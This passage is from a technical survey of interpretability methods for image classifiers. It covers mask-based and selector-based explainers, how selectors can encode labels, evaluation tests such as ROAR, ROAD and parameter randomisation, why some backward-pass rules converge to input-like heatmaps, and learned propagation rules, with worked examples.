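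In the pointing game, which counts how often the peak of a heatmap falls on the named object, extremal perturbations scored 88.0% on the PASCAL test images with VGG-16, compared with 76.3% for the gradient and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre. The game measures agreement with human labels, so a method that correctly showed a classifier relying on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce would lose points.

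The same optimisation works on a layer's channels instead of pixels, and later researchers trained masks on the internal components of language models. In 2020, other researchers used a mask loss to train the multipliers of a backward pass. For images, the main drawback was slowness, as Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 optimisation steps for each mask and computed masks for six areas.

### Selectors trained across a dataset

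A second network can learn to produce the masks. It trains once on many inputs, then explains a new one in a single forward pass. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this with L2X, which has a *selector* that takes the whole input and chooses $k$ features, and a *predictor* that receives only those features and is trained to reproduce the output of the model under study.

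Chen and colleagues derive the objective from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They want the $k$ features $x_S$ that carry the most information about the model's output $y$. Computing this exactly requires the probability of $y$ given every possible subset of features, so they replace it with the predictor $g$, which gives a lower bound:

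$$\max_{\text{selector},\,g}\ \mathbb E\big[\log g(y\mid x_S)\big].$$

The two networks train together on this quantity. Choosing features is a discrete step with no gradient, so a smooth random approximation replaces it during training.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary with the input. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and the objective includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature kept. A third network takes the entire input, but it is used only to make the gradient estimates less noisy.

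L2X performed well in its first tests. On film reviews averaging 231 words, Chen and colleagues blanked out all but the ten selected words, and the original classifier still gave the same label for 90.8% of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full review. On handwritten 3s and 8s, the original classifier repeated its label 95.8% of the time when it was given only four of the 49 image patches. Rerunning the original classifier is a stricter test than the training objective, because that classifier could not adapt to the selector.

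*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate for the original model, and that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the surrogate gives the correct probabilities for each set of visible features. The joint objective does not enforce this.

### How a selector can encode the label

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, A and B, and the top two corner pixels are the same shade of grey in every image, so they carry no evidence about the class. A selector classifies the whole image, then reveals only the left corner for A or the right corner for B and turns every other pixel black. The predictor soon learns that a grey pixel on the left means A and one on the right means B, and it is always correct.

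This arrangement scores better under the objective than an honest one. The table uses a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ per pixel and assumes that an honest explanation needs 20 pixels.

| What the selector reveals | Mean log-likelihood | Mean number of pixels | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Twenty pixels that show the class | 0 | 20 | −0.20 |
| Left corner for A, right corner for B | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
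| Nothing for A, right corner for B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.005 |

In this failure, called *encoding*, the pattern of selected pixels conveys the prediction regardless of the pixels' values. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that encoding is the best solution under general conditions. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal jointly trained selector reveals at most one feature. The first condition always holds when the target is a model's predicted label. An image of 784 pixels offers 785 ways to reveal at most one pixel, which is more than enough to encode ten digits. Revealing up to two pixels gives 307,721 patterns, enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well.

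These codes can arise in actual training. When Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits and limited it to one pixel per image, its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

A subtler failure is to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, cardiac imaging should be used to estimate the patient's risk, while if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and reveal only the relevant scan. The predictor then infers the troponin level from which scan it receives, so the explanation omits troponin for every patient even though every prediction depends on it.

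They tested this on synthetic data with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which group of the other features produced the label, so the eleventh should appear in every explanation. Across three datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. According to the theory, a perfectly optimised selector would never select it, so better training would make these explanations worse.

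### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning the selector's code by training it on random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. Since these masks contain no information about the label, the predictor can learn only from the visible values. REAL-X trains the selector against this predictor. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained in the same way, to score any method's selections.

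In the corner-pixel case, a predictor trained on random masks is given grey corners equally often in both classes, so it assigns each class a probability of one half. The code no longer works, and the selector must select pixels that actually differ between the classes.

In the digit experiment, each method was tuned to use as few pixels as possible while staying within 5% of the 97.8% accuracy of a model given the whole image. BASE-X is a control that shares REAL-X's optimiser but trains its two networks jointly.

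| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to about chance level for ten digits. The comparison with BASE-X shows that REAL-X's advantage comes from separating the two networks, not from a better optimiser. But the tuning rule favours codes because they need the fewest pixels. Chen and colleagues' four-patch result also shows that L2X doesn't always collapse this way.

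Encoding also appeared in a medical task, for which Jethani and colleagues used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart. The jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% accurate under EVAL-X, which is close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The ranking shows that the other methods' high accuracy came from selections in which experts saw less evidence, but it doesn't show that a classifier used the regions the radiologists preferred.

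On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's.

EVAL-X favours REAL-X, which was trained against the same kind of model. It may also be unreliable for very small selections. Its training masks keep each of 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 visible, give or take a few dozen, so it is almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of the eleven synthetic features, and found only small differences. Random masks can cover every subset of eleven features, but not every subset of an image's pixels.

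Random masks also don't prevent the selector from cherry-picking evidence. Suppose an image has three pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and its class is the majority colour. One random pixel predicts the class 75% of the time. A selector that sees all three can always reveal a pixel of the majority colour, so an evaluator that predicts the visible colour is always correct. The revealed pixel is real evidence of the class, but the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy come from the selector's choice of pixel.

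### Deletion scores and retraining

As Arras and colleagues warned, the model in a deletion test may be reacting to the holes in the image rather than to the loss of evidence. If a mask is trained on deletion and then graded by deletion, its score doesn't show which of the two the model is reacting to.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a solution. ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. Jethani and colleagues cite the paper's finding that many gradient-based rankings were often no better than random ones.

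Because ROAR retrains the model, however, it measures what information remains in the data rather than what the original model used. If two pixels always have the same value and the original model uses only one, removing that one would ruin the original model's accuracy but leave the retrained model's intact, because the retrained model can learn from the other pixel. ROAR also requires a new training run for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

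It can learn codes too, as Jethani and colleagues point out. The corner-pixel case separates four ways of checking a selection:

| Model that reads the masked image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictor trained with the selector | 100% |
| New model trained on the masked images, as in ROAR | 100% |
| Original model | 50%, if it gives both nearly black images the same label |
| Model trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X | 50% |

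This leak can occur without a trained selector. Removing the pixels highlighted by an accurate heatmap of a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a retrained model can recognise the outline. The model's accuracy then stays high, so the heatmap gets a poor ROAR score despite being accurate. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region strongly affected the results of such tests, independently of the pixel values it contained. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. It uses the original model without retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. The filled images are closer to natural ones, but the network may still respond to them differently.

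### Trained explainers in 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods leave the model under study unchanged and have no jointly trained predictor. *A Self-Supervised Attribution Method for Explaining Neural Networks*, Xia's 2024–2025 master's thesis, trains a scorer on a frozen classifier's internal activations. The scores multiply the input, and the scorer learns to keep the classifier's loss low while using few high scores. Since the classifier can't adapt, it can't learn a corner-pixel code, but it can still react to unnatural inputs, as in 2017. The scorer reads activations because, Xia argues, if it read the raw input it would have to solve the classification task itself, with no information from the model it should explain.

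Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, don't train a mask at all. They predict ablation effects. Their method, VSTREAM, explains models that reason in text about an image, and it scores the regions of the image while the model is still writing. The effect of a region is the fall in the log-probability of a passage when the model can't attend to that region. Measuring this directly requires extra runs of the model for every passage, so they estimate it from attention weights that the model has already computed:

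$$\hat\Delta_k=\sum_{\ell,h}w_{\ell h}\,a_k^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $a_k^{(\ell,h)}$ is the average attention from the passage to region $k$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The only learned parameters are the weights $w_{\ell h}$, one per head, or 1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. To fit them, Kang and colleagues ablated 32 random combinations of regions for each of 2,000 examples and maximised the correlation between predicted and measured effects. This took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

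On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VSTREAM's estimates scored 0.72 for how well they predicted ablation effects. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, scored 0.71, plain averaged attention 0.40 and random scores 0.31. VSTREAM took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens and AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds. VSTREAM is therefore much faster but barely more accurate, and Kang and colleagues chose its training loss to suit the evaluation metric, an advantage that AttnLRP didn't have.

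Encoding isn't a concern here because no second network takes the selected regions as input, and the target is a measured effect of the model. The estimator can still be wrong on inputs unlike its training examples. Kang and colleagues took their attention features only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, but a user debugging the model will mostly look at cases where it was wrong.

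## 2018 to 2020: tests of whether a modified backward pass depends on the model

A deletion test changes the input and keeps the model fixed. From 2018, researchers also kept the image fixed, replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, and checked whether the heatmap changed. A heatmap that doesn't change can't depend on what those weights had learned. Most of the modified backward rules then in use failed this check at least in part, as did PatternAttribution, even though its backward weights come from data.

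### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defined the test as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random ones and compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

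In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They measured how similar the maps were using the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on these measures.

Randomising the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages changed the plain gradient's heatmap, but guided backpropagation's heatmap showed no change at any stage. Part of this result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt and colleagues later confirmed. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomised. In their own runs, the maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, so guided backpropagation does fail the test, but less completely than it first seemed.

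With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stays visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. A black background scores zero whatever the gradient is, so the product resembles the picture even when the gradient is noise.

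Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model, and found some of them very similar. A single convolutional layer with random 3 by 3 filters illustrates why. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the gradient even without training.

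### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In the same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the failure mathematically. Take one hidden layer of units with random filters $w$, each connected to the output by a random weight $v$. The backward pass adds up the filters of the active units, each multiplied by its $v$. A unit is active only if $w^\top x>0$, so the active filters all point to the same side as the input, and on average they point along it. Under the plain gradient, $v$ is negative as often as positive, and the filters cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so they don't. If all the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a unit is

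$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,v)\big]\;\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^\top x>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

which is the input multiplied by a constant, whatever class the output represents.

Eight hidden units, with filters of length 1 pointing 45 degrees apart, are enough to show the effect roughly. At $x=(2,1)$, the filters at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees are active. The table compares two outputs with exactly opposite weights.

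| Output weights of the active units | Gradient | Cosine with input | Guided backpropagation | Cosine with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1,-1,+1,-1$ | $(0.41,\ -1)$ | −0.07 | $(1.41,\ 0)$ | 0.89 |
| $-1,+1,-1,+1$ | $(-0.41,\ 1)$ | 0.07 | $(1,\ 1)$ | 0.95 |

The gradient reverses when the output reverses, but guided backpropagation points roughly towards the input in both cases. With more random filters, it would align more closely with the input.

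In a convolutional network, $x$ is a small patch of the image, so a moderate number of filters is enough to recover it. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand random filters recover a 3 by 3 colour patch with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random layer of 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat, while a fully connected layer of 4,096 random units produced noise. Deconvolution also produced noise, because it does not use information about which units were active. Max-pooling mostly selects active units, so adding it restored this information, and deconvolution then reproduced the cat. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' observation that deconvolution fails without max-pooling.

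The theorem assumes random filters, so it doesn't directly cover trained ones. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers remove some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation reconstructs the rest. On VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". This changed the gradient map greatly but barely affected the guided backpropagation map. Across 10,000 images, switching from one randomly chosen class to another changed the gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps.

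### Why a chain of positive matrices settles on one map

Nie and colleagues' argument depends on the extra ReLU in the backward pass, which LRP doesn't have. Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for LRP's positive-only rule, which multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. The backward pass is therefore a product of such matrices applied to a vector that selects the class. They proved that this product approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of matrices grows. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ and turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector $c$. The signal from the later layers can then change the size or sign of the heatmap, but not its pattern.

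Suppose that every layer uses the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its first column gives the credit that reaches the two inputs from the first unit above, and its second column does the same for the second unit. If the two top units represent two classes, the columns of the product are the heatmaps for those classes.

| Layers | Product | Cosine between columns | First input's share, class 1 | First input's share, class 2 |
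|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.80 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.976 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | $\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.997 | 52% | 48% |

The difference between the two shares shrinks by a factor of three at every layer, so after 16 layers it is about two parts in a hundred million. A completeness check does not detect this. Dividing $A$ by 3 makes each column sum to 1, so every layer passes on exactly the relevance it receives even as the two heatmaps converge.

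The proof is geometric. Every column of a product is a positive combination of the columns of the first matrix, so it lies in the cone they span, and each further matrix narrows the cone. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A convolution with 1 by 1 filters only mixes channels at the same location, so the convergence stays within each location. Larger filters overlap, which spreads the convergence across the image, though more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

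Negative entries can prevent the collapse but don't guarantee it. Changing one sign gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose columns are perpendicular and stay perpendicular in every power. If both off-diagonal entries are −1, the cosines are −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997, and the two classes end up with nearly the same heatmap in opposite signs.

### Which methods survived

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence without randomising any weights. They ran the trained network forwards on an image, replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, and propagated each vector backwards with the same rule. If the cosine similarity between the two approaches 1 towards the input, the rule is discarding information from the later layers. They did this for 200 images each on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer classifier. They also ran the parameter randomisation test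 and compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a random class.

| Method | Result of the cosine test |
|---|---|
| LRP-0, equivalent here to gradient times input | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |
| LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ | Converges, among the fastest |
| LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha=2,\ \beta=-1$ | Converges |
| LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha=5,\ \beta=-4$ | Converges less strongly on VGG-16, with noisy heatmaps |
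| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Kim and colleagues' thresholding rule | Converge |
| PatternNet | Converges, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Converges more slowly, but still exponentially |

The converging methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, except for the $\alpha=5$ setting on VGG-16. Even on the six-layer network, the median for positive-only LRP was within a millionth of 1. The other tests divided the methods the same way. On VGG-16, positive-only LRP gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

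DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights move credit between the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT also converged.

The common practice of mixing rules across layers only partly avoids the problem. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, randomising the weights mainly changed the strength of each coarse region in the heatmap, while the fine detail within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, where the last convolutional layers have a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, the mixture still converged across the whole image.

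### How PatternAttribution fared

Fitting the backward weights to data didn't prevent convergence. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, PatternAttribution's heatmap changed sign but otherwise looked the same.

For PatternNet, the fitting explains much of the result. It turns the weights of all neurons in a layer towards the same dominant direction in the data, so their patterns become alike. The ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its second largest is one measure of how close the matrix is to rank one, and it was above 6 for almost all of the VGG-16 pattern matrices. Sixt and colleagues accept that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the data.

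That defence doesn't apply to PatternAttribution, whose purpose is to divide up the output. Some of its backward weights $w_ia_i$ can be negative, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Sixt and colleagues have no proof that it must converge. Instead they show that the first singular value is far more dominant in these matrices than in the plain weight matrices, and that some successive layers line up in a way that increases this dominance. They studied only one set of fitted patterns, so a different fit might behave better.

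Convergence is compatible with the two-part pattern's clear win in Kindermans and colleagues' deletion test, which tracked the probability of one class per image. An ImageNet picture usually contains one main object, so a heatmap that outlines that object will rank the patches well even if it would have outlined the same object for any other class. The criterion $\rho$ could not have detected the problem either, because it is computed separately for each neuron.

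This can be acceptable for some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the diagnosis and the images contain no conflicting evidence. But a user who wants to know why the model chose one class over another can't rely on such a heatmap.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The results of these tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation does depend on training in some way. Nie and colleagues' account may explain how, since convolutional layers trained to recognise digits could filter out the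 shape. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports, as Sixt and colleagues did, that DeepLIFT and methods with unmodified gradients respond to randomisation, but it also reports that results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Binder was one of LRP's developers. On three ImageNet classifiers, his group blurred the regions of each image that each method scored highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the prediction substantially more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

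One reason for this gap is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two heatmaps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to its minimum size. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from this.

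The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the later layers can't either, whether trained or randomised, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank in both cases. Large activations also tend to remain important. If one activation is ten times another and both get new random weights, the smaller one makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so the explanation should also have stayed similar.

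They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but that the size of the effect shouldn't decide between two methods that pass. This is a fair limit on the parameter randomisation test, but it doesn't remove the evidence for convergence, because the cosine test and the comparison between the cat and the spaniel both leave the trained network intact. Noise can't explain those results either, because it would make heatmaps less alike.

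In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) attribute the clean pictures, the good deletion scores and the insensitivity to random weights to the removal of negative terms from the backward signal. Guided backpropagation, Kim and colleagues' thresholding rule and positive-only LRP all remove these terms. Doing so increases the signal's inner product with the layer's activations, which brings the result closer to the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that the result is approximately the input for a wide random network with one hidden layer. This extends Nie and colleagues' theorem to more rules and to weights that needn't be normally distributed.

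They interpret such a heatmap as the input information that the model uses, rather than as a score for each input. On this view, Binder and colleagues' deletion results are weaker evidence for guided backpropagation and LRP than they appear. A heatmap that copies the strongly active parts of an image will do well on a test that deletes those parts, even if it does not reflect how the later layers used them.

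### What this means for learned rules

Training a backward rule on deletion scores could lead to the same kind of solution. If the rule learns to suppress negative signals, the heatmaps become cleaner and may score better, but the later layers lose their influence on the pattern. A completeness target wouldn't prevent this, as the 2 by 2 example shows. The rule therefore needs a separate check of whether its heatmaps depend on the later layers. The propagation rules trained separately for each image in 2020 were not checked in this way. The cosine test suits this because it needs only a few extra backward passes.

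If the randomisation score were added to the training objective, it could stop showing whether the rule depends on the model, because an optimiser rewarded for a low SSIM after randomisation could just add noise to the heatmap. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026) evaluates a handwritten rule that replaces the ReLU's on-off gate with a gradual one in the backward pass. It reports faithfulness scores and, separately, how much each explanation changes when the class being explained is swapped for a random other one.

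## 2020: propagation rules trained separately for each image

*Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) learns a backward rule by training on the network's final output. Kindermans and colleagues had already learned backward weights, but without using that output. The training signal follows Fong and Vedaldi, who trained masks on the final output with no special backward rule. The 2020 method sends a signal back through the network, replacing each nonlinearity's derivative with trainable parameters. It trains these parameters with a mask loss, starting from scratch for each image, so two photographs of the same animal get different propagation rules.

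They argued that no single handwritten rule suits every model and every image. Some rules pick up irrelevant fine detail such as grass and the edges of trees, while others produce output that hardly changes when the user asks about a different class. A rule that works on a plain background may fail on a cluttered one.

### One training step

The method repeats the following steps for one image and one frozen network:

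1. Run the image forwards and choose the class to explain, which in their main experiments is the network's top prediction.
2. Start a backward pass with a signal of 1 at that class's score and 0 at all the others. At each nonlinearity, a trainable module computes the signal to pass down.
3. Multiply the signal that reaches each pixel by the pixel's value. This is gradient times input with a modified gradient.
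4. Turn the resulting attribution map into two masks, one that hides the highest-scoring pixels and one that hides the lowest-scoring pixels.
5. Run both masked images forwards and record the class score, before the softmax that converts scores to probabilities.
6. Compute the loss, update the modules' parameters and return to step 2.

Only the modules' parameters change. With VGG-16, processing an image took about three seconds on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. Yang and colleagues also adopted the reference input from DeepLIFT. They ran an all-zero image through the network and subtracted its activations from those of the real image.

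### The trainable module

Write $s_{c,p}$ for the signal that arrives at channel $c$ and position $p$, where a channel is the output of one filter over the whole image. There are two designs:

$$\text{one parameter per channel:}\quad s'_{c,p}=\theta_c\,s_{c,p},\qquad\qquad \text{one parameter per position:}\quad s'_{c,p}=\tanh(\theta_{c,p}\,s_{c,p}).$$

In the per-channel design, a filter's signal gets the same multiplier everywhere in the image. In the per-position design, which Yang and colleagues used for their main results, every output of every filter has its own parameter. The tanh function keeps the signal between −1 and 1. Neither design shares parameters between layers.

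The paper is not quite consistent about what the parameters multiply. Its defining equation applies the module to the backward signal, as above, but its implementation notes refer to "the input feature map", which could also mean the forward-pass activations.

If the equation is right, the module removes the ReLU's gate, so a unit that was off in the forward pass can still pass a signal to the layer below, as in deconvolution. A negative parameter also flips the signal's sign, which no handwritten ReLU rule does.

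### From the map to the loss

The method first scales the attribution map to run from 0 to 1. With $A$ for the scaled map and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the two masks are

$$M^{\text{top}}=\sigma\big(-10\,(A-0.75)\big),\qquad M^{\text{bottom}}=\sigma\big(10\,(A-0.25)\big).$$

| Scaled attribution | Share of the pixel kept by $M^{\text{top}}$ | Share kept by $M^{\text{bottom}}$ |
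|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 8% | 99.9% |

Each mask multiplies the image $x$, and $F$ gives the class score. Yang and colleagues' *sign-aware loss* has one term for each mask:

$$L^{\text{top}}=F(x\circ M^{\text{top}})-F(x),\qquad L^{\text{bottom}}=F(x)-F(x\circ M^{\text{bottom}}).$$

The training adds these terms and a penalty on how much the masks hide:

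$$L=L^{\text{top}}+L^{\text{bottom}}+\lambda\big(\|1-M^{\text{top}}\|_1+\|1-M^{\text{bottom}}\|_1\big),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

Minimising the loss means finding a small deletion that lowers the class score and another small deletion that raises it. Lowering the score is the deletion objective from 2017, except that a backward pass now produces the mask. The original score $F(x)$ cancels when the two terms are added, so the loss compares the two masked images only with each other.

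If the scaling step subtracts the map's minimum and divides by its range, which is the usual way to scale values to between 0 and 1, then adding a constant to every attribution or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore can't enforce completeness. Despite its name, it can't enforce correct signs either, because it is the same whether the lowest scores are negative or just small.

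### Differentiating the backward pass

A training step needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. Here the parameters are part of the backward pass, which computes the attribution map by differentiation, so the update has to differentiate the result again. Yang and colleagues call these second-order gradients. Libraries such as PyTorch can compute them because they can differentiate a gradient like any other computed quantity.

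The network from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. It computes $y=h_2-h_1$, with $h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$. At $x=(2,1)$, signals of $-1$ and $+1$ arrive at $h_1$ and $h_2$. Multiplying them by $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives $x_1$ a total signal of $m_2-m_1$ and $x_2$ a total signal of $m_2+m_1$, so the attributions are

$$R=\big(2(m_2-m_1),\ m_2+m_1\big).$$

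The derivatives of the two attributions with respect to $m_1$ are −2 and 1. Suppose the objective is the squared error between $R$ and the effects of zeroing each input, $(1,2)$. With both multipliers at 1, $R$ is $(0,2)$, and the derivative of the error with respect to $R$ is $(-2,0)$. The derivative of the error with respect to $m_1$ is $(-2)(-2)+0\cdot 1=4$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $m_1$ from 1 to 0.6, which happens to be the value that minimises the error while $m_2$ stays at 1.

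Other researchers differentiate attributions to change the model while keeping the rule fixed. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a model during training when an attribution shows that it relies on an unwanted concept. With a penalty based on gradient times input, the model sometimes satisfied the objective by no longer encoding the concept at all, although the aim was only to stop the output from depending on it.

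### Two multipliers can produce any answer

With $m_2$ fixed at 1, the value of $m_1$ depends on the objective. Completeness requires $3m_2-m_1=2$, so $m_1=1$ and the attribution is gradient times input, $(0,2)$. The least-squares fit to the deletion effects gives $m_1=0.6$ and the attribution $(0.8,1.6)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists completeness and the response to removing features as measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and here they lead to different rules.

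If both multipliers are free, any pair of attributions is possible. To get $(R_1,R_2)$, set

$$m_1=\frac{R_2}{2}-\frac{R_1}{4},\qquad m_2=\frac{R_2}{2}+\frac{R_1}{4}.$$

| $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Attributions | Same answer as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $(0,\ 2)$ | Gradient times input |
| 0 | 1 | $(2,\ 1)$ | Guided backpropagation times input |
| 0 | 0.67 | $(1.33,\ 0.67)$ | Positive-only LRP |
| 0.625 | 0.875 | $(0.5,\ 1.5)$ | RevealCancel |
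| 0.75 | 1.25 | $(1,\ 2)$ | Zeroing each input in turn |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | $(2,\ 0)$ | None: all the credit goes to $x_1$ |
| 4.75 | 2.25 | $(-5,\ 7)$ | None: an absurd answer that sums to 2 |

The row for $(1,2)$ fits the deletion effects perfectly, but this is no evidence that the backward pass explains anything, because the multipliers would have fit $(2,0)$ or $(-5,7)$ just as well. All the information in the answer came from the target, and deleting each input would have given the same numbers without a backward pass.

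Yang and colleagues' own loss is even less selective on this network. Scaling two attributions to the range from 0 to 1 always turns the smaller into 0 and the larger into 1. If $x_2$ ranks higher, the masked images score 0.15 and 1.15 and the loss is about −0.81, compared with about 1.18 if $x_1$ ranks higher. Every choice with $3m_1>m_2$ therefore gives the same lower loss. With $m_2=1$, that includes $m_1=1$, $m_1=0.6$ and also $m_1=4$, which gives $(-6,5)$. This is an extreme case, because a real image has many pixels with intermediate values that do affect the loss, but it has the same cause as the missing completeness constraint.

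### Counting the parameters for VGG-16

A count of VGG-16's convolutional layers suggests that the per-position design doesn't restrict the possible maps more in that network than in this toy one.

| Layers | Positions × channels in each | Per-position parameters | Per-channel parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 6,422,528 | 128 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 3,211,264 | 256 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 2,408,448 | 768 |
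| 3 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 1,204,224 | 1,536 |
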